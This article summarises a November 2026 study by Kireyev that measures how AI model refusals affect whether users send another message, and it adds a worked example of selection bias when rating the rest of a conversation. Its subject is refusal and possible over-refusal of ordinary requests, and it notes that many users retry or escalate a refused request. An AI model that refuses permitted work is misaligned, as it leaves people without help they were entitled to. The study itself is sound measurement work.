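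The study, from November 2026, covers 15 mostly older models in two public collections of conversations. Another language model labels each first reply as a refusal or not, and the outcome is whether the user then sends another message. To compare similar prompts, Kireyev represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and adds a score for how risky the content is. Some estimates match refused conversations with answered ones whose prompts are nearly identical. The main estimate uses every risky prompt and adjusts for how likely the model was to refuse it and how likely the user was to continue.

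Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six there was no clear effect. Before adjustment, users of the model Koala-13b continued 21 points less often after a refusal, but after adjustment the difference is about 3 points. Refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and the users who write them tend to leave early whatever the reply.

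When the prompts are identical and the model's settings are fixed, sampling assigns refusals almost at random. This is less convincing for paraphrases, because a small difference in wording might affect the refusal and also indicate a different sort of user. Kireyev calculates that in six of the thirteen combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the matched result. A weaker one could overturn the result in the other seven. The method also fails when a model almost always refuses, because there are too few answered prompts for comparison.

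The outcome also measures only whether the user sends another message in the same conversation, so someone who pastes a refused prompt into a new conversation counts as having left. Users who continue aren't necessarily satisfied, either. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points, although the interval runs from −5.9 to 22.2. Of the non-empty messages that followed that model's refusals, 78% retried or escalated the refused request.

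Kireyev stops at the next message. An operator with user ratings might also want to compare how users rate the rest of the conversation, but only those who stay can rate it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 users continue after an answer. Of these, 200 are easy to please, and 80% of them rate the later replies as good. The other 200 are demanding, and 40% of them rate the later replies as good. After a refusal, all 200 easy-to-please users continue, but only 40 of the demanding ones do. Suppose also that the refusal doesn't change what anyone thinks of later replies.

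Among users who stay, 60% give good ratings after an answer and 73% do after a refusal. Refusing seems to improve the conversation by 13 points, but its only effect was to drive away 160 users, most of whom would have been critical. The bias could run the other way in a log full of people retrying a refused request, because the users who stay may be the most annoyed.

Counting all 1,000 users removes the illusion, since 24% stay and give a good rating after an answer, compared with 18% after a refusal. But this score counts everyone who leaves as a failure, and many people leave after an answer because they got what they came for. It would be better for the operator to ask for a rating of the first reply, before anyone has a reason to leave, and to count the users who don't respond.
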